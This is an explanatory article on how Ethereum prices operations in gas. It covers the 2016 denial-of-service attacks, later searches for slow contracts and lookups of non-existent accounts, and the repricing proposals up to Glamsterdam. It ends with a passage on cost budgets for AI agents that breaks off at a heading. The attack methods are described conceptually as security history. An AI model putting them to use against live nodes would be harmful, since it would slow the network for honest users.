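Every machine on the network stores Ethereum's state, which consists of all account balances and all contracts' code and data. The EXTCODESIZE opcode returns the length of another contract's code. In 2016 it cost 20 gas, as much as four multiplications, although machines often had to read the contract from disk.

*FAQ* (Jameson, 2016) dates the start of the attacks to 18 September. Ethereum's developers were gathering in Shanghai for a conference at the time and later called them the Shanghai attacks. On 22 September, *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* (Wilcke, 2016) warned miners that hostile transactions were calling EXTCODESIZE about 50,000 times per block. (A denial-of-service, or DoS, attack keeps a system too busy to serve its users.) At 20 gas each, the EXTCODESIZE calls used 1 million gas per block, well within the block gas limit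 of the time.

Buterin reported the same day, in *Transaction spam attack* (2016), that some of these blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to validate. The network produced blocks two to three times more slowly than usual, but its machines still agreed on the contents of the blockchain, and none of the clients, the programs that machines run to take part in the network, stopped completely. In *Broken Metre* (2020), Perez and Livshits later replayed the hostile transactions on a rented cloud machine, where each took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction.

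Ethereum's designers originally aimed for one unit of gas per microsecond of work, so 20 gas should have covered 20 microseconds. Dividing 20 to 60 seconds by 50,000 calls gives 400 to 1,200 microseconds per call, so the price was too low by a factor of roughly 20 to 60.

The gas schedule is part of the protocol, so developers could not correct the price without a fork. In the meantime, Buterin recommended that miners vote to lower the block gas limit to 1.5 million, about a third of the previous limit, and that anyone running a machine give it a larger cache. Developers also worked on a change to the mining software that would halve a miner's target for the limit after any block that took longer than 5 seconds to process. By 13 October the attacks had changed, and *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* (Swende, 2016) asked miners to lower the limit to 500,000 gas.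 Lowering the limit reduces the damage from any underpriced operation, including ones nobody has identified yet, but it restricts honest users just as much. A block of 500,000 gas has room for only 23 simple payments.

### Nineteen million empty accounts

The SUICIDE opcode, since renamed SELFDESTRUCT, deleted a contract and sent its remaining ether to an address specified by the contract. It cost no gas because the designers wanted to encourage people to remove unused contracts, as Perez and Livshits explain. If no account existed at the receiving address, the machine created one for free, whereas creating an account with an ordinary call cost 25,000 gas.

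The attacker used this to fill the state with empty accounts, about 19 million of them according to ethos.dev. Creating them at the regular price would have used 475 billion gas, enough to fill more than 86,000 blocks of 5.5 million gas each. The new accounts quickly used up machines' memory. Geth, the client written in Go, was affected most because it used memory less efficiently than the other clients.

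The EXTCODESIZE attack had delayed blocks only while it lasted, but the empty accounts stayed in the state after the attacker stopped, and every machine had to keep storing them.

### The price rises of EIP-150

Improvements to the clients had made the network more resilient by October, but Swende concluded that the prices had to change too. Buterin (2016) argued in the proposal *Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations* (EIP-150) that operations that read the state would otherwise remain by far the easiest known way to slow the network. The new prices took effect on 18 October 2016.

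| Operation | Gas before | Gas after |
|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE (get the length of another contract's code) | 20 | 700 |
| EXTCODECOPY (copy another contract's code), base price | 20 | 700 |
| BALANCE (look up an account's balance) | 20 | 400 |
| SLOAD (read a storage slot) | 50 | 200 |
| CALL and two variants (run another contract) | 40 | 700 |
| SELFDESTRUCT | 0 | 5,000, plus 25,000 if it creates an account |

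Buterin based the read prices on a target of about 8 megabytes for the data a machine would have to read to process a block. He then added 300 gas to the price of operations that load a contract's code. He recommended a block gas limit of 5.5 million so that the network could still process as many ordinary transactions as before. He also changed how much gas a contract can pass to another contract it calls. Under the new limit and price, a block had room for at most 7,857 uses of EXTCODESIZE, which would have taken about 3 to 9 seconds at the speeds of September 2016.

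Week in Ethereum News reported that the attacker then tried BALANCE, even at its new price, and EXP, which raises one number to the power of another. EXP does not touch the disk, but a large exponent makes it slow. Buterin (2016), in *EIP-160*, cited benchmarks suggesting that its price was too low by a factor of about 4 to 8, and developers raised the charge for each byte of the exponent from 10 gas to 50.

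That change came with a second fork on 22 November, which Jameson (2016), in *Hard Fork No. 4*, describes as the less urgent half of the response. The fork limited a contract's code to 24,576 bytes, because an attacker could otherwise have made machines load very large contracts repeatedly at a fixed price. It also made machines delete any empty account that a transaction touched, so someone had to send transactions touching all 19 million empty accounts to remove them.

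The cleanup had removed about 4 million accounts by 24 November, when it caused geth and Parity, the two main clients, to begin producing different blockchains. According to ethos.dev, a transaction had touched empty accounts and then run out of gas. Geth should have restored the accounts, but it left them deleted. Its developers corrected the fault, and the network returned to a single blockchain.

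### How the state outgrew its prices

A client stores the state as a tree and finds an account by following branches from the root. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) puts the path at six to nine steps. Each step is a database lookup, which may require several disk reads. An account's place in the tree depends on a hash, a scrambled version of its address, so accounts that people use together are scattered at random and one lookup rarely speeds up the next. As the number of accounts grows, the tree becomes denser and lookups slow down, but their price in gas stays the same until developers change it.

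In *EIP-1884*, Swende (2019) measured this drift for storage reads by processing the blockchain's history in geth. The 2016 price increase reduced execution time relative to gas from about 67 to 23 on his scale. Although nobody attacked the network or changed the opcode in the meantime, the ratio was back near its old level around block 5 million and averaged about 150 by block 7 million, more than twice its level before the increase.

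The proposal raised the price of a storage read from 200 to 800 gas and of a balance lookup from 400 to 700, starting in December 2019. Buterin had suggested at least 500 gas for all such reads on the day of the EXTCODESIZE attack, but EIP-150 set both lower. Swende expected the drift to continue and warned that the prices might need correcting again unless someone found a way to shrink the state.

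### Searching for slow contracts

Developers had previously corrected prices after an attack or after measuring a particular operation. Perez and Livshits searched systematically for mispriced combinations of instructions. They first replayed two and a half months of transactions from 2018 in a modified version of aleth, a C++ client, and timed every instruction.

Gas prices did not match running times even for arithmetic. Multiplication and division each cost 5 gas, but an average division took 476 nanoseconds and a multiplication 97. EXP, which developers had repriced in 2016, used about ten times as much gas as division but took 40% less time. The discrepancies were larger among operations that might read from disk. BALANCE and BLOCKHASH, which looks up the identifier of a recent block, took almost the same time on average (762 and 768 microseconds), but BALANCE cost 400 gas and BLOCKHASH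 cost 20.

Even the average time for such operations predicted poorly how long a single execution would take. The standard deviation for EXTCODESIZE was 245 microseconds, larger than its mean of 221. Much of this variation came from caching. Perez and Livshits generated 100 large contracts and ran each one repeatedly, with and without clearing the operating system's cache. The contracts ran 24 to 33 times as fast with the cache, though they used the same amount of gas. Smaller contracts, which used about 100,000 gas instead of 800,000, ran only twice as fast with the cache, since most of their data stayed in memory anyway.

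They also tested how long data stays cached by repeatedly running a series of full blocks in the same order. With 14 blocks in the series, repeat runs soon took about 6 seconds in total. With 16 blocks they took about 85 seconds, because by the time a block came round again, the others had pushed its data out of the cache. The time an operation took therefore depended on what the machine had done shortly before, which a table with one price per operation cannot reflect.

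To find the worst combinations, Perez and Livshits used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It worked as follows:

1. The algorithm generated random valid programs, choosing operations more often if they had been slow for their price in the earlier measurements.
2. It ran each program and computed its throughput, the gas used divided by the time taken. Low throughput meant a cheap but slow program.
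3. It combined parts of different programs and replaced some operations at random to produce the next generation.
4. It repeated the cycle, favoring the programs with the lowest throughput.

The programs did not have to do anything useful. An average transaction on the same machine ran at about 20 million gas per second. The first generation of programs ran at 1.25 million, and after some 200 generations the speed levelled off near 110,000, more than 180 times slower than average. The slowest set of programs used 9.9 million gas, about one full block at the time, and took 93 seconds to run. The network produced a block roughly every 13 seconds, so a machine running them would have fallen about seven blocks behind.

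Perez and Livshits report that the attack also worked on other clients. Ten million gas of attack code took 76 seconds to run on geth and 47 on Parity. Parity still took 18 seconds on a faster server. At the prices of early 2020, keeping an ordinary machine busy for the 13 seconds between blocks would have cost about $0.74 in fees. They could not estimate how many machines would have fallen behind, because nobody knew what hardware most operators used.

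The evidence for other clients is weaker than for aleth. ChainSecurity's *Disclosure* (2021) reports that when security researchers reran the evolved programs on geth and Parity, most blocks took only about 1 second on modern hardware with large, already filled caches. The search had adapted its programs to one client and one state of the cache. Some programs also looked up particular recent blocks, and would have become fast once those blocks were too old to look up. *Broken Metre* gives 75.6 seconds for geth, with a standard deviation of 2.42. ChainSecurity gives the same two numbers for a much simpler contract of its own, so the figure in *Broken Metre* may describe that contract instead.

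### Accounts that do not exist

Hubert Ritzdorf and Matthias Egli, who had rerun the programs, devised the simpler contract. They noticed that the genetic algorithm was converging on balance lookups, and looked for an attack that would work whatever the cache contained. Their contract looked up accounts that did not exist. A cache helps with data that someone has used before, but there are so many possible addresses that an attacker can use a new one every time. The client then has to search the tree to determine that the account does not exist.

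They measured how long 10 million gas worth of such lookups took on a standard cloud machine with 16 GB of memory. ChainSecurity lists the mean times for four opcodes.

| Opcode | Price in October 2019 | Parity | geth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALANCE | 400 gas | 89.4 s | 75.6 s |
| EXTCODEHASH (get a fingerprint of a contract's code) | 400 gas | 91.3 s | 68.8 s |
| EXTCODESIZE | 700 gas | 49.7 s | 37.3 s |
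| STATICCALL (call a contract without letting it change data) | 700 gas | 48.1 s | 34.7 s |

Swende's price rise, due two months later, would bring the first two opcodes in the table up to 700 gas. This probably would not stop attacks that used them, because the last two already cost that much and an attacker could still use them to make a block take 35 to 50 seconds.

Ritzdorf, Egli and Perez submitted their findings to the Ethereum Foundation's bug bounty program in early October 2019. The foundation privately informed the developers of geth, Parity and aleth the same day, and later paid a $5,000 reward. A repair took much longer. Swende and Szilagyi recall that the previous price rise had already annoyed developers by breaking some contracts, while users and miners were pressing for a higher block gas limit, which would have made the attack worse. In December the company behind Parity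 stopped maintaining its client, and another team had to take over.

The Ethereum Foundation published the details on 18 May 2021, more than 19 months after the report. By then the weakness was, in Swende and Szilagyi's words, an "open secret". Someone had disclosed it publicly by mistake at least once, and developers had alluded to it in their open meetings. There is no record of anyone using it against the network.

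### An average price and a worst-case user

Swende (2020), in *EIP-2583*, considered three ways to price an Ethereum lookup, which is fast if the data is cached and slow if it isn't. A price based on cached data would be too low for uncached lookups. A price based on normal use, which is roughly what Ethereum had, would be too low for anyone who deliberately avoided the cache. A price based on uncached data would make almost every contract much more expensive to run, and if developers then raised the block gas limit to compensate, attackers could again fit their slow lookups into a block.

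A small calculation shows how large the gap can be. Let h be the share of lookups that find their data in the cache, a the cost of such a hit and b the cost of a miss. The average cost is

p = h × a + (1 − h) × b.

Suppose a lookup takes work a when it hits the cache and b when it misses, and the price p equals the average work of ordinary lookups. An attacker who causes only misses then makes the machine do b/p times as much work as the gas pays for. If b is 28 times a, about the ratio that Perez and Livshits measured for whole contracts, and 95% of ordinary lookups are hits, then p is 2.35a and the attacker gets almost 12 times the work paid for. A better cache speeds up ordinary blocks, which widens the gap between them and hostile ones. If it raises the share of hits to 99% and developers lower the price to match the new average, p falls to 1.27a and the attacker gets 22 times the work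 paid for.

The prices of 2016 failed in a similar way. Prices based on average or typical past use don't protect against an attacker, who can choose to run only the operations that take the most work. In ordinary use, a free SUICIDE opcode suited owners who were clearing away old contracts, and 20 gas may have been enough for EXTCODESIZE if the contract was already in memory.

Developers can narrow the gap by setting separate prices for the uses of an operation that take little work and those that take a lot. Swende had already done this in EIP-1884. Contracts often used the BALANCE opcode to check their own balance, which was readily available to the virtual machine, but the same opcode could be used to look up any account on the network. He added a new opcode for a contract's own balance at 5 gas and raised the price of BALANCE to 700.

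### Charging more for the first access

Swende first proposed a penalty of about 2,000 extra gas for each lookup of an account that does not exist. An attacker with 10 million gas could then make about 3,700 of these lookups instead of 14,000.

Szilagyi found a way around the penalty. The machine has to finish the search before it can determine whether the penalty applies, so if the program does not have enough gas left to pay, the work has already been done. An attacker could have one contract call another for each lookup and give it only enough gas for the search. The second contract would fail, but the first could continue. Each lookup would then use about 1,500 gas however high the penalty was, which allows some 6,700 lookups. Making the calling contract pay the shortfall would have prevented this, but a called contract could then have used more of its caller's gas than it was given.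 The developers abandoned the idea.

Ethereum's developers adopted a simpler scheme, EIP-2929, which took effect on 15 April 2021. *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* (Buterin and Swende, 2020) proposed that the virtual machine keep a list of every account and storage slot a transaction has touched. The first access to an item would cost today's price of 2,600 gas for an account or 2,100 for a slot, and each later access in the same transaction would cost 100. The machine can check the list before it does the lookup, so it can always charge for the work before doing it.

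At the old price of 800 gas per read, a contract that read the same slot ten times used 8,000 gas. Under the new rule, the first read uses 2,100 gas and each of the other nine uses 100, for a total of 3,000. A contract that reads ten different slots once each also used 8,000 gas before, but now uses 21,000. Attackers need to read many different slots, whereas many honest contracts read the same slot repeatedly. When Swende recomputed the gas use of transactions on a test network, it rose by only 2.36% on average, and a few transactions used over 10% less gas.

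The list resets with each transaction. If two transactions in a block read the same slot, both pay the full price, although the machine probably has the data in its cache the second time. This overcharges the second sender but does not give an attacker cheap disk reads.

Buterin and Swende expected the change to reduce the longest processing time to between 7 and 27 seconds, about a third of the 20 to 80 seconds reported in *Broken Metre*. The *Broken Metre* figure is a poor baseline because it came from replaying 2016 transactions that paid 20 gas per lookup, and the price had since risen to 700. The geth developers' later benchmarks are better evidence because they compare the same attack before and after the change.

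The benchmarks also cover a second remedy, a snapshot that Szilagyi had added to geth. The snapshot is a flat copy of the state that the client can search directly instead of following the tree, and it takes up another 25 GB of disk space. Swende and Szilagyi give these times for 25 million gas of the attack.

| | Without snapshot | With snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 14.3 s | 1.5 s |
| New prices | about 3.1 s | about 0.3 s |

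The new prices made the attack about five times weaker and the snapshot made it about ten times weaker, for a combined reduction of about fifty times. The new prices applied to every client on the network, while the snapshot protected only the machines that used it. Together they gave machines time to spare, though Swende and Szilagyi expected lookups without a snapshot to keep getting slower as the state grew.

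### Prices since 2021

The state has grown considerably since 2021, and the prices set that year are now due for correction too. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers remeasure gas schedules regularly rather than treat them as constants. In *EIP-8038*, Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025) propose raising the charge for first accessing an account from 2,600 to 3,000 gas and keeping the charge for first reading a storage slot at 2,100. They would also raise the charge for changing a slot's value, not counting the charge for accessing the slot, from about 2,800 to 10,000.

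The proposal bases its access prices on lookups without a cache, and in general on the slowest client, which is much closer to Swende's third possibility than to an average. Ordinary users can afford these prices because the full charge applies only once per item in each transaction. The proposal also adds 100 gas to EXTCODESIZE, the opcode used in the first attack, because a client must read its database twice to execute it and the current price covers only one read. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* that these changes are going to the test network unaltered.

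## How prices are measured, split by resource and changed

To set a gas price, developers measure how long an operation takes and decide how much gas to charge for that time. The result depends on the machine and client they test. A price based on time leaves out other resources, such as the disk space that new data occupies for years. Correcting a price can also break published contracts that rely on the old one.

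### From running time to price

Most operations finish in well under a microsecond, too fast to time individually. Chen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum*, extracted the code for each operation from geth and ran it 50 million times with random inputs on a desktop computer. Division took 10.4 seconds, or 208 nanoseconds per run. Signed division, which also handles negative numbers, took 45 seconds, or 900 nanoseconds per run, yet both operations cost 5 gas. Signed division was slower because geth's code for it needed up to 11 steps of large-number arithmetic, compared with at most 4 for ordinary division.

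To turn running times into prices, developers need a target for how much running time one unit of gas should cover. Ethereum's original target was one microsecond, or 1,000 nanoseconds. By that target, an operation that averages 35,000 nanoseconds per unit of gas is priced 35 times too low.

Chen and colleagues measured only processor time, in an artificial environment. Yang, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism*, instead replayed real transactions and timed every opcode in more than 2 million blocks from after the price rises of 2016. They ran the tests on a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory and a fast solid-state disk, and on an office desktop with a slower disk, where the client could use 8 gigabytes of memory while a web browser and other programs were running.

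| Opcode | Server, mean (median) | Desktop, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCKHASH (identify a recent block) | 34,343 (110) | 35,156 (117) |
| SLOAD (read a storage slot) | 921 (32) | 16,808 (31) |
| BALANCE (look up an account's balance) | 867 (596) | 12,883 (7,070) |
| SDIV (signed division) | 85 (64) | 26,854 (85) |
| MSTORE (write to working memory) | 144 (134) | 143 (126) |

*Nanoseconds per unit of gas; the target was 1,000.*

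BALANCE cost 400 gas at the time. Based on its mean running time, it should have cost about 350 gas on the server and about 5,150 on the desktop, roughly 15 times as much. If developers price for the server, owners of ordinary computers fall behind when many transactions look up balances, but pricing for the desktop makes every user pay more because the weakest machines are slow. Yang and colleagues concluded that the prices of the time favored operators with powerful hardware, and suggested that networks recommend a minimum hardware specification.

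Some of the desktop's averages are unreliable. Signed division does not use the disk, and three quarters of its runs took no more than 126 nanoseconds per unit of gas, so its mean of 26,854 must come from a few extremely slow runs. Other programs competing for the processor are a likely cause. The result for BALANCE is more reliable, because the desktop's median was also 12 times the server's.

Yang and colleagues tested only the C++ client, which ran BLOCKHASH as a small contract inside a second virtual machine. They noted that another client might run it much faster, so the operation would not be underpriced there. They also could not repeat the original calibration, because Ethereum's designers had not identified the machine they used. Since the study replayed ordinary transactions, its averages describe typical use rather than the worst case.

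Developers now start from a target speed for the whole network. If clients should process R units of gas per second and an operation takes t seconds, its price should be R × t. The original target amounts to 1 million gas per second. At 100 million, an operation that takes 30 microseconds should cost 3,000 gas. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting in June, describes the coming prices as tied to clients' measured performance. Some current prices are too high, which wastes capacity, and others are too low, which prevents developers from raising the block gas limit. Participants in the forum discussion of Silva and colleagues' EIP-8038 want tests of different storage operations to run at about the same gas per second, except for writes that create new data, whose price has to cover more than running time.

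### Raising the price of unusual use

Chen and colleagues doubted that any fixed price would stay correct, because the factors behind an operation's cost keep changing. They proposed a schedule that reacts to use. The virtual machine counts how often a transaction executes each operation, and charges extra once the count passes a threshold:

threshold = max(5, average + 3 × standard deviation).

The average and standard deviation describe how often earlier transactions executed that operation. Above the threshold, the price becomes

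basic price + 2^(count / threshold − 1).

Ordinary transactions rarely used EXTCODESIZE, the opcode exploited in the first attack of 2016, so its threshold was 5. The surcharge is 2 gas for the tenth execution, 512 for the fiftieth and about 456,000 for the ninety-ninth. The method does not require anyone to know which operations are underpriced.

On a private blockchain, Chen and colleagues simulated the 2016 attack with a single transaction of 4 million gas. The transaction executed EXTCODESIZE 92,494 times at the original prices and 99 times with the surcharge. The fixed price of 700 gas that Ethereum adopted would have allowed about 5,500 executions. To measure the effect on honest users, they replayed 84 transactions from ten contracts. Fifteen used more gas than before, and the total rose by 0.018%.

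That sample is small, and the surcharge depends on how often a program uses an operation rather than on how much work the operation causes. Someone running a legitimate contract that looks up 100 balances in one transaction could therefore pay as much as an attacker. Stricter settings stopped the simulated attack after 48 executions instead of 99, but ordinary users paid more.

The count also resets with every transaction, so the surcharge does not limit how often a whole block can execute an operation. Chen and colleagues relied on the fixed fee of 21,000 gas per transaction to discourage many small transactions. They also assumed that the transactions used to compute the average were harmless. An attacker who contributed enough of those transactions could raise the threshold, so they recommended averaging over about 10,000 transactions to make this harder.

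### Why one limit cannot cover several resources

Even with accurate prices, a single gas limit has a weakness if a machine can use its disk and processor at the same time. Suppose a machine can complete both 10,000 disk reads and 10,000 batches of arithmetic in the time available for one block, and each read or batch costs 1,000 gas. Blocks usually contain equal numbers of both, so the operators set the block limit at 20 million gas, which keeps the disk and processor fully busy.

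Suppose that one program only reads from disk, another only calculates, and each uses 20 million gas. The first makes 20,000 reads, which takes the disk twice as long as the block allows while the processor is almost idle. The second runs 20,000 batches and overloads the processor by the same factor. The operators could halve the limit to keep both programs within the allowed time, but an ordinary mixed block would then use only half of each resource. Separate limits of 10 million gas for disk and 10 million for arithmetic would stop both programs in time and still let a mixed block use each resource fully.

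| Limit | Program that only reads | Program that only calculates | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million gas in total | Disk at 200% | Processor at 200% | Both at 100% |
| 10 million gas in total | Disk at 100% | Processor at 100% | Both at 50% |
| 10 million gas for each | Disk at 100% | Processor at 100% | Both at 100% |

A single limit would be good enough if programs always used the same mix of resources. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) compared the mix on Ethereum and Base by sampling 3,000 blocks a day from both chains throughout 2025. Base is a separate, faster chain that runs the same virtual machine at the same opcode prices and posts a record of its results to Ethereum. Storage writes accounted for 34.9% of the gas that programs used on Ethereum, while on Base storage reads accounted for 29.2% and computation for 24.3%. First accesses, which are more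 likely to need the disk, made up 49.7% of storage reads on Base and 39.6% on Ethereum.

The mix of resources used also changed on Ethereum itself. After its block gas limit doubled during 2025, computation took up a larger share of the gas, as it does on Base, although opcode prices stayed the same. Heimbach and Babel conclude that a single limit leaves some resources overused and others underused whenever the mix shifts, and that manual repricing has usually come late. Their percentages are shares of gas, not of time, so they show that what programs did had changed but not how close any machine came to its limits.

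The same transaction can also use different amounts of gas depending on the chain's state when it runs. Heimbach and Babel estimated the gas for sampled transactions against several recent states of each chain. The estimate varied for 13.9% of transactions on Ethereum and 46.0% on Base. A sender has to choose a gas limit before knowing what the state will be, and on a busy chain many other transactions may run first.

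### A separate meter for permanent data

Unlike processor time, disk space does not become free again when the next block begins. Heimbach and Babel found that stored state grew by 30 GB on Ethereum in 2025 and by 435 GB on Base. Gas use was a poor measure of what caused this growth. Simple payments used 6.7% of Ethereum's gas but contributed 15.4% of its state growth, because a payment to an unused address creates an account that every machine has to store.

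Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade would price and meter new state separately. *EIP-8037*, by Silva, Dietrichs and colleagues, proposes a uniform charge for each byte that a transaction adds to the state, whether as an account, a storage slot or a contract's code. Client code published on docs.rs sets the charge at 1,530 gas per byte and counts a new slot as 64 bytes and a new account as 120. Filling an empty slot would therefore use 97,920 gas for the new state alone, compared with 20,000 today. Creating an account would use 183,600, compared with 25,000 today when a contract creates one by sending it ether.

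At these prices, new state would quickly fill a block if it shared a limit with everything else. EIP-8037 gives it a separate limit, so a rush to create accounts does not take space away from computation.

The price per byte assumes a particular block gas limit. At a meeting that the Ethereum Foundation (2026) described in May, developers settled on a fixed price and chose 200 million gas as a credible block limit after the upgrade. But Silva (2026) notes in *EIP-8368* that the price is based on a reference limit of 150 million. If blocks spent an average of half their gas limit on new state, the state would grow by about 129 GB a year with a 150 million limit and 172 GB with a 200 million limit. Silva's proposal has a placeholder for a recalculated price but does not yet contain one.

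*Failure modes in EIP-8037 and state-gas scaling* examines what happens if users do not split their gas about equally between new state and everything else. One limit fills up while the other still has room, and the network loses much of the extra capacity the upgrade should bring. Developers could correct the state limit by hand in a later fork or let the price adjust automatically.

The Robust Incentives Group's *EIP-8075*, which is not part of Glamsterdam, describes such an automatic price. The protocol would track how much state each block creates and adjust the price after every block, aiming for 250 MiB of new state a day, or about 96 GB a year. The group estimates that blocks could then hold 50% to 300% more operations of other kinds than if developers only raised the price of state. Unlike Chen and colleagues' surcharge, this price would be the same for every transaction in a block.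 It would also change slowly enough for senders to choose a sensible gas limit.

### Contracts that depend on old prices

Once a contract is on the blockchain, its author generally cannot edit the code. If the code depends on an operation having a certain price, a change to the gas schedule can make the contract fail.

Contracts commonly assume that 2,300 gas is enough for a recipient's code to handle a payment. The code receives that amount when a contract sends ether with the standard *transfer* or *send* function of Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language. Leaving other charges aside, 2,300 gas once covered 11 storage reads at 200 gas each. In December 2019, EIP-1884 raised the price of a read to 800 gas, so the same amount covered only two. For a recipient that read three slots whenever it was paid, the reads went from 600 gas to 2,400, and the payment failed. Since 2021, when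 the price of the first read of a slot rose to 2,100 gas, the allowance has covered only one such read.

Some effects of a price change are harder to notice than a failed payment. A contract can call another with a fixed amount of gas and carry on if the call fails. After a price rise, the called contract may run out of gas where it previously did not, and the first contract may treat this as a deliberate refusal. Other contracts use the amount of gas remaining to determine their next step, so a price change can alter what they do without causing any error.

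Glamsterdam raises both kinds of state price, with EIP-8037 covering the creation of state and EIP-8038 covering access to it. Before the upgrade reached the main test networks, the Foundation replayed past transactions at the new prices. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) sorts the results into four groups:

- Most transactions ran exactly as before.
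- Some succeeded but used a different amount of gas or differed in another detail.
- Some ran out of gas at their original limit but succeeded with a higher one.
- Some failed even with a much higher limit.

Users can fix the third group by changing the limit in their wallet or other software. The fourth group is harder to fix because the gas amount is usually hard-coded in the contract. This group also includes transactions signed in advance with a limit that is now too low. The Foundation published a search tool for affected contracts and began contacting the teams most at risk.

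### The delay to Glamsterdam

According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements*, the upgrade took effect on the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026 and was due on a second one, Hoodi, on 26 October. On 22 October, the Foundation postponed the Hoodi activation while developers looked for a solution to a security problem. Marius van der Wijden, a developer, wrote on the Foundation's blog on 6 November that the security firm ChainSecurity had found a few projects that would become vulnerable because they relied on conditions that EIP-8037 and EIP-8038 would no longer guarantee.

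Thompson (2026), in *Ethereum Split Over Glamsterdam Gas Compatibility Fixes*, reported a few days later that they disagreed over two proposals to protect older contracts. They adopted neither, and decided on a call on 26 November to go ahead without changing the protocol. On 1 December the Foundation announced that Hoodi would activate the upgrade on 15 December. The network's block gas limit will rise to 200 million at the same time.

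Estimates of how many contracts are at risk vary widely, partly because they count different things. The Foundation described the number as small in August, and van der Wijden mentioned only "a few projects". Chowdhary reports that security reviews found roughly 200 issues, none of them critical, but one issue can affect many copies of the same contract. The highest and least certain figure, up to 15,000 contracts, comes from Basis Desk's *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026), an AI-generated news article. Some of the contracts that could break may also be unused or hold no money.

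The Foundation argues that some breakage is acceptable because raising the block gas limit at current prices would make slow blocks easier to produce and let the state grow faster. *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), the official list of the upgrade's contents, includes both repricing proposals but gives no activation date for Ethereum's main network. Developers had not chosen one by early December 2026.

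## What an AI agent's budget has to count

Ethereum's developers set a price for every operation, and any machine on the network can recount the gas a transaction used. The owner of an AI agent can do neither, because model providers and tool vendors set the prices and the model usually runs on the provider's machines, where the owner cannot observe it. The owner can still choose the budget's unit, but each obvious unit fails to count something.

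### Calls, tokens, dollars or time

Model calls are the easiest to count, because the owner's software makes them. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks for building agents, and all of them could cap the number of steps an agent takes. But one call can cost thousands of times as much as another. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of overspending by agents, describes a call that processed up to 2 million tokens, whereas a short question and its answer may use a few hundred. In Khan's tests of spending caps, agents limited only by their number of steps spent up to about 14 times the intended amount.

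Counting tool calls helps to limit tool fees and side effects such as sent emails. But a cap on tool calls doesn't limit an agent that only calls the model, and a call to a free calculator counts as much as a paid search. The count also leaves out the size of a tool's result, which the model may read again on every later call. Owners can cap expensive tools individually. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, research agents with a total of 100,000 tokens also had a limit of six web searches.

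Counting tokens measures the model's work more closely than counting calls, but it leaves out tool fees and price differences between tokens. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and a large model's tokens cost more than a small one's. Ye and Tan divide tokens into input, reasoning and output. They reason that the task largely determines the input, so they subtract input tokens from the budget and treat the rest as what the agent can control. This works for a single call, but in a long run the agent's own tool calls determine most of the input.

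A dollar budget can cover both tokens and tool fees, much as gas covers both storage and computation. It doesn't count anything that isn't billed, such as work on the owner's own computer. The software usually calculates the dollar figure itself from token counts and a stored price list, so the figure is wrong if the list is out of date. Khan's dollar cap therefore explicitly assumes stable prices.

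The owner can measure elapsed time without the provider's help, but elapsed time is a poor measure of spending. An agent waiting for a slow website spends almost nothing, while ten subagents working in parallel can spend ten times as much per minute as one.

A dollar budget comes closest to counting everything the owner will pay. A cap on calls or time is still useful alongside it, because the cap works even when the dollar figure is late or wrong.

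### The cost of a run

For a run of N model calls, the cost is

C = Σ (pᵢ × a + oᵢ × b) + F,

where pᵢ and oᵢ are the input and output tokens of call i, a and b are the prices of one input token and one output token, and F is the total of all tool fees. If the agent switches between models, a and b change from call to call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, price agent sessions with the same sum, leaving out F. They take the token counts from the provider's reports and the prices from its published list.

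Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens, output costs $10 per million, and each web search costs 1 cent. An agent makes 10 calls, reads 65,000 tokens in total, writes 500 tokens per call and searches nine times. It spends 13 cents on input, 5 cents on output and 9 cents on searches. A budget that counted only tokens would leave out the searches, which are a third of the 27-cent total.

### How repeated context grows

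The software sends the earlier results again with every call, so the agent in this example reads 65,000 tokens, although its task and all nine search results total only 11,000. Some providers store the conversation themselves, but Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier results can still count as input on later calls.

Let P be the number of tokens in the starting context and T the number in each tool result. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, and the last of N calls reads P + (N − 1)T. Adding them up gives

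N × P + (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) × T = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T.

The following table uses P = 2,000, T = 1,000, the prices and output from the example, and one search between consecutive calls.

| Calls | Input from starting context | Input from tool results | Total input | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 | $0.27 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 1,225,000 | 1,325,000 | $3.39 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 4,950,000 | 5,150,000 | $11.79 |

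The longer run makes ten times as many calls as the short one, but it reads 79 times as much input and costs about 44 times as much. Input accounts for about half the cost of the short run and 87% of the cost of the longer one. An agent's bill contains a squared term, like Ethereum's price for memory, but here it arises simply because the model has to reread its history.

The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which usually stay in the context too. If each message adds 500 tokens, T is effectively 1,500, and the model reads 7,625,000 tokens over 100 calls.

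Each equal increase in the budget therefore adds fewer calls than the last. With the values in the table, a budget of 1 million input tokens allows 43 calls. Doubling it to 2 million allows 61, which is 18 more.

The cost of a tool result also depends on when it arrives. If a 10,000-token document arrives after the first of 100 calls, the other 99 calls each include it as input, which adds 990,000 tokens and costs $1.98. If it arrives just before the last call, it costs $0.02. The software cannot calculate the final cost of a result when it arrives, because the number of remaining calls is not yet known.

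Software can slow this growth by shortening or summarizing old results, at the risk of losing something the agent needs. Khan quotes a maintainer of the agent framework smolagents saying the team decided not to truncate an agent's earlier steps because that would introduce silent errors. A malicious tool can also inflate the context.

### Cached input

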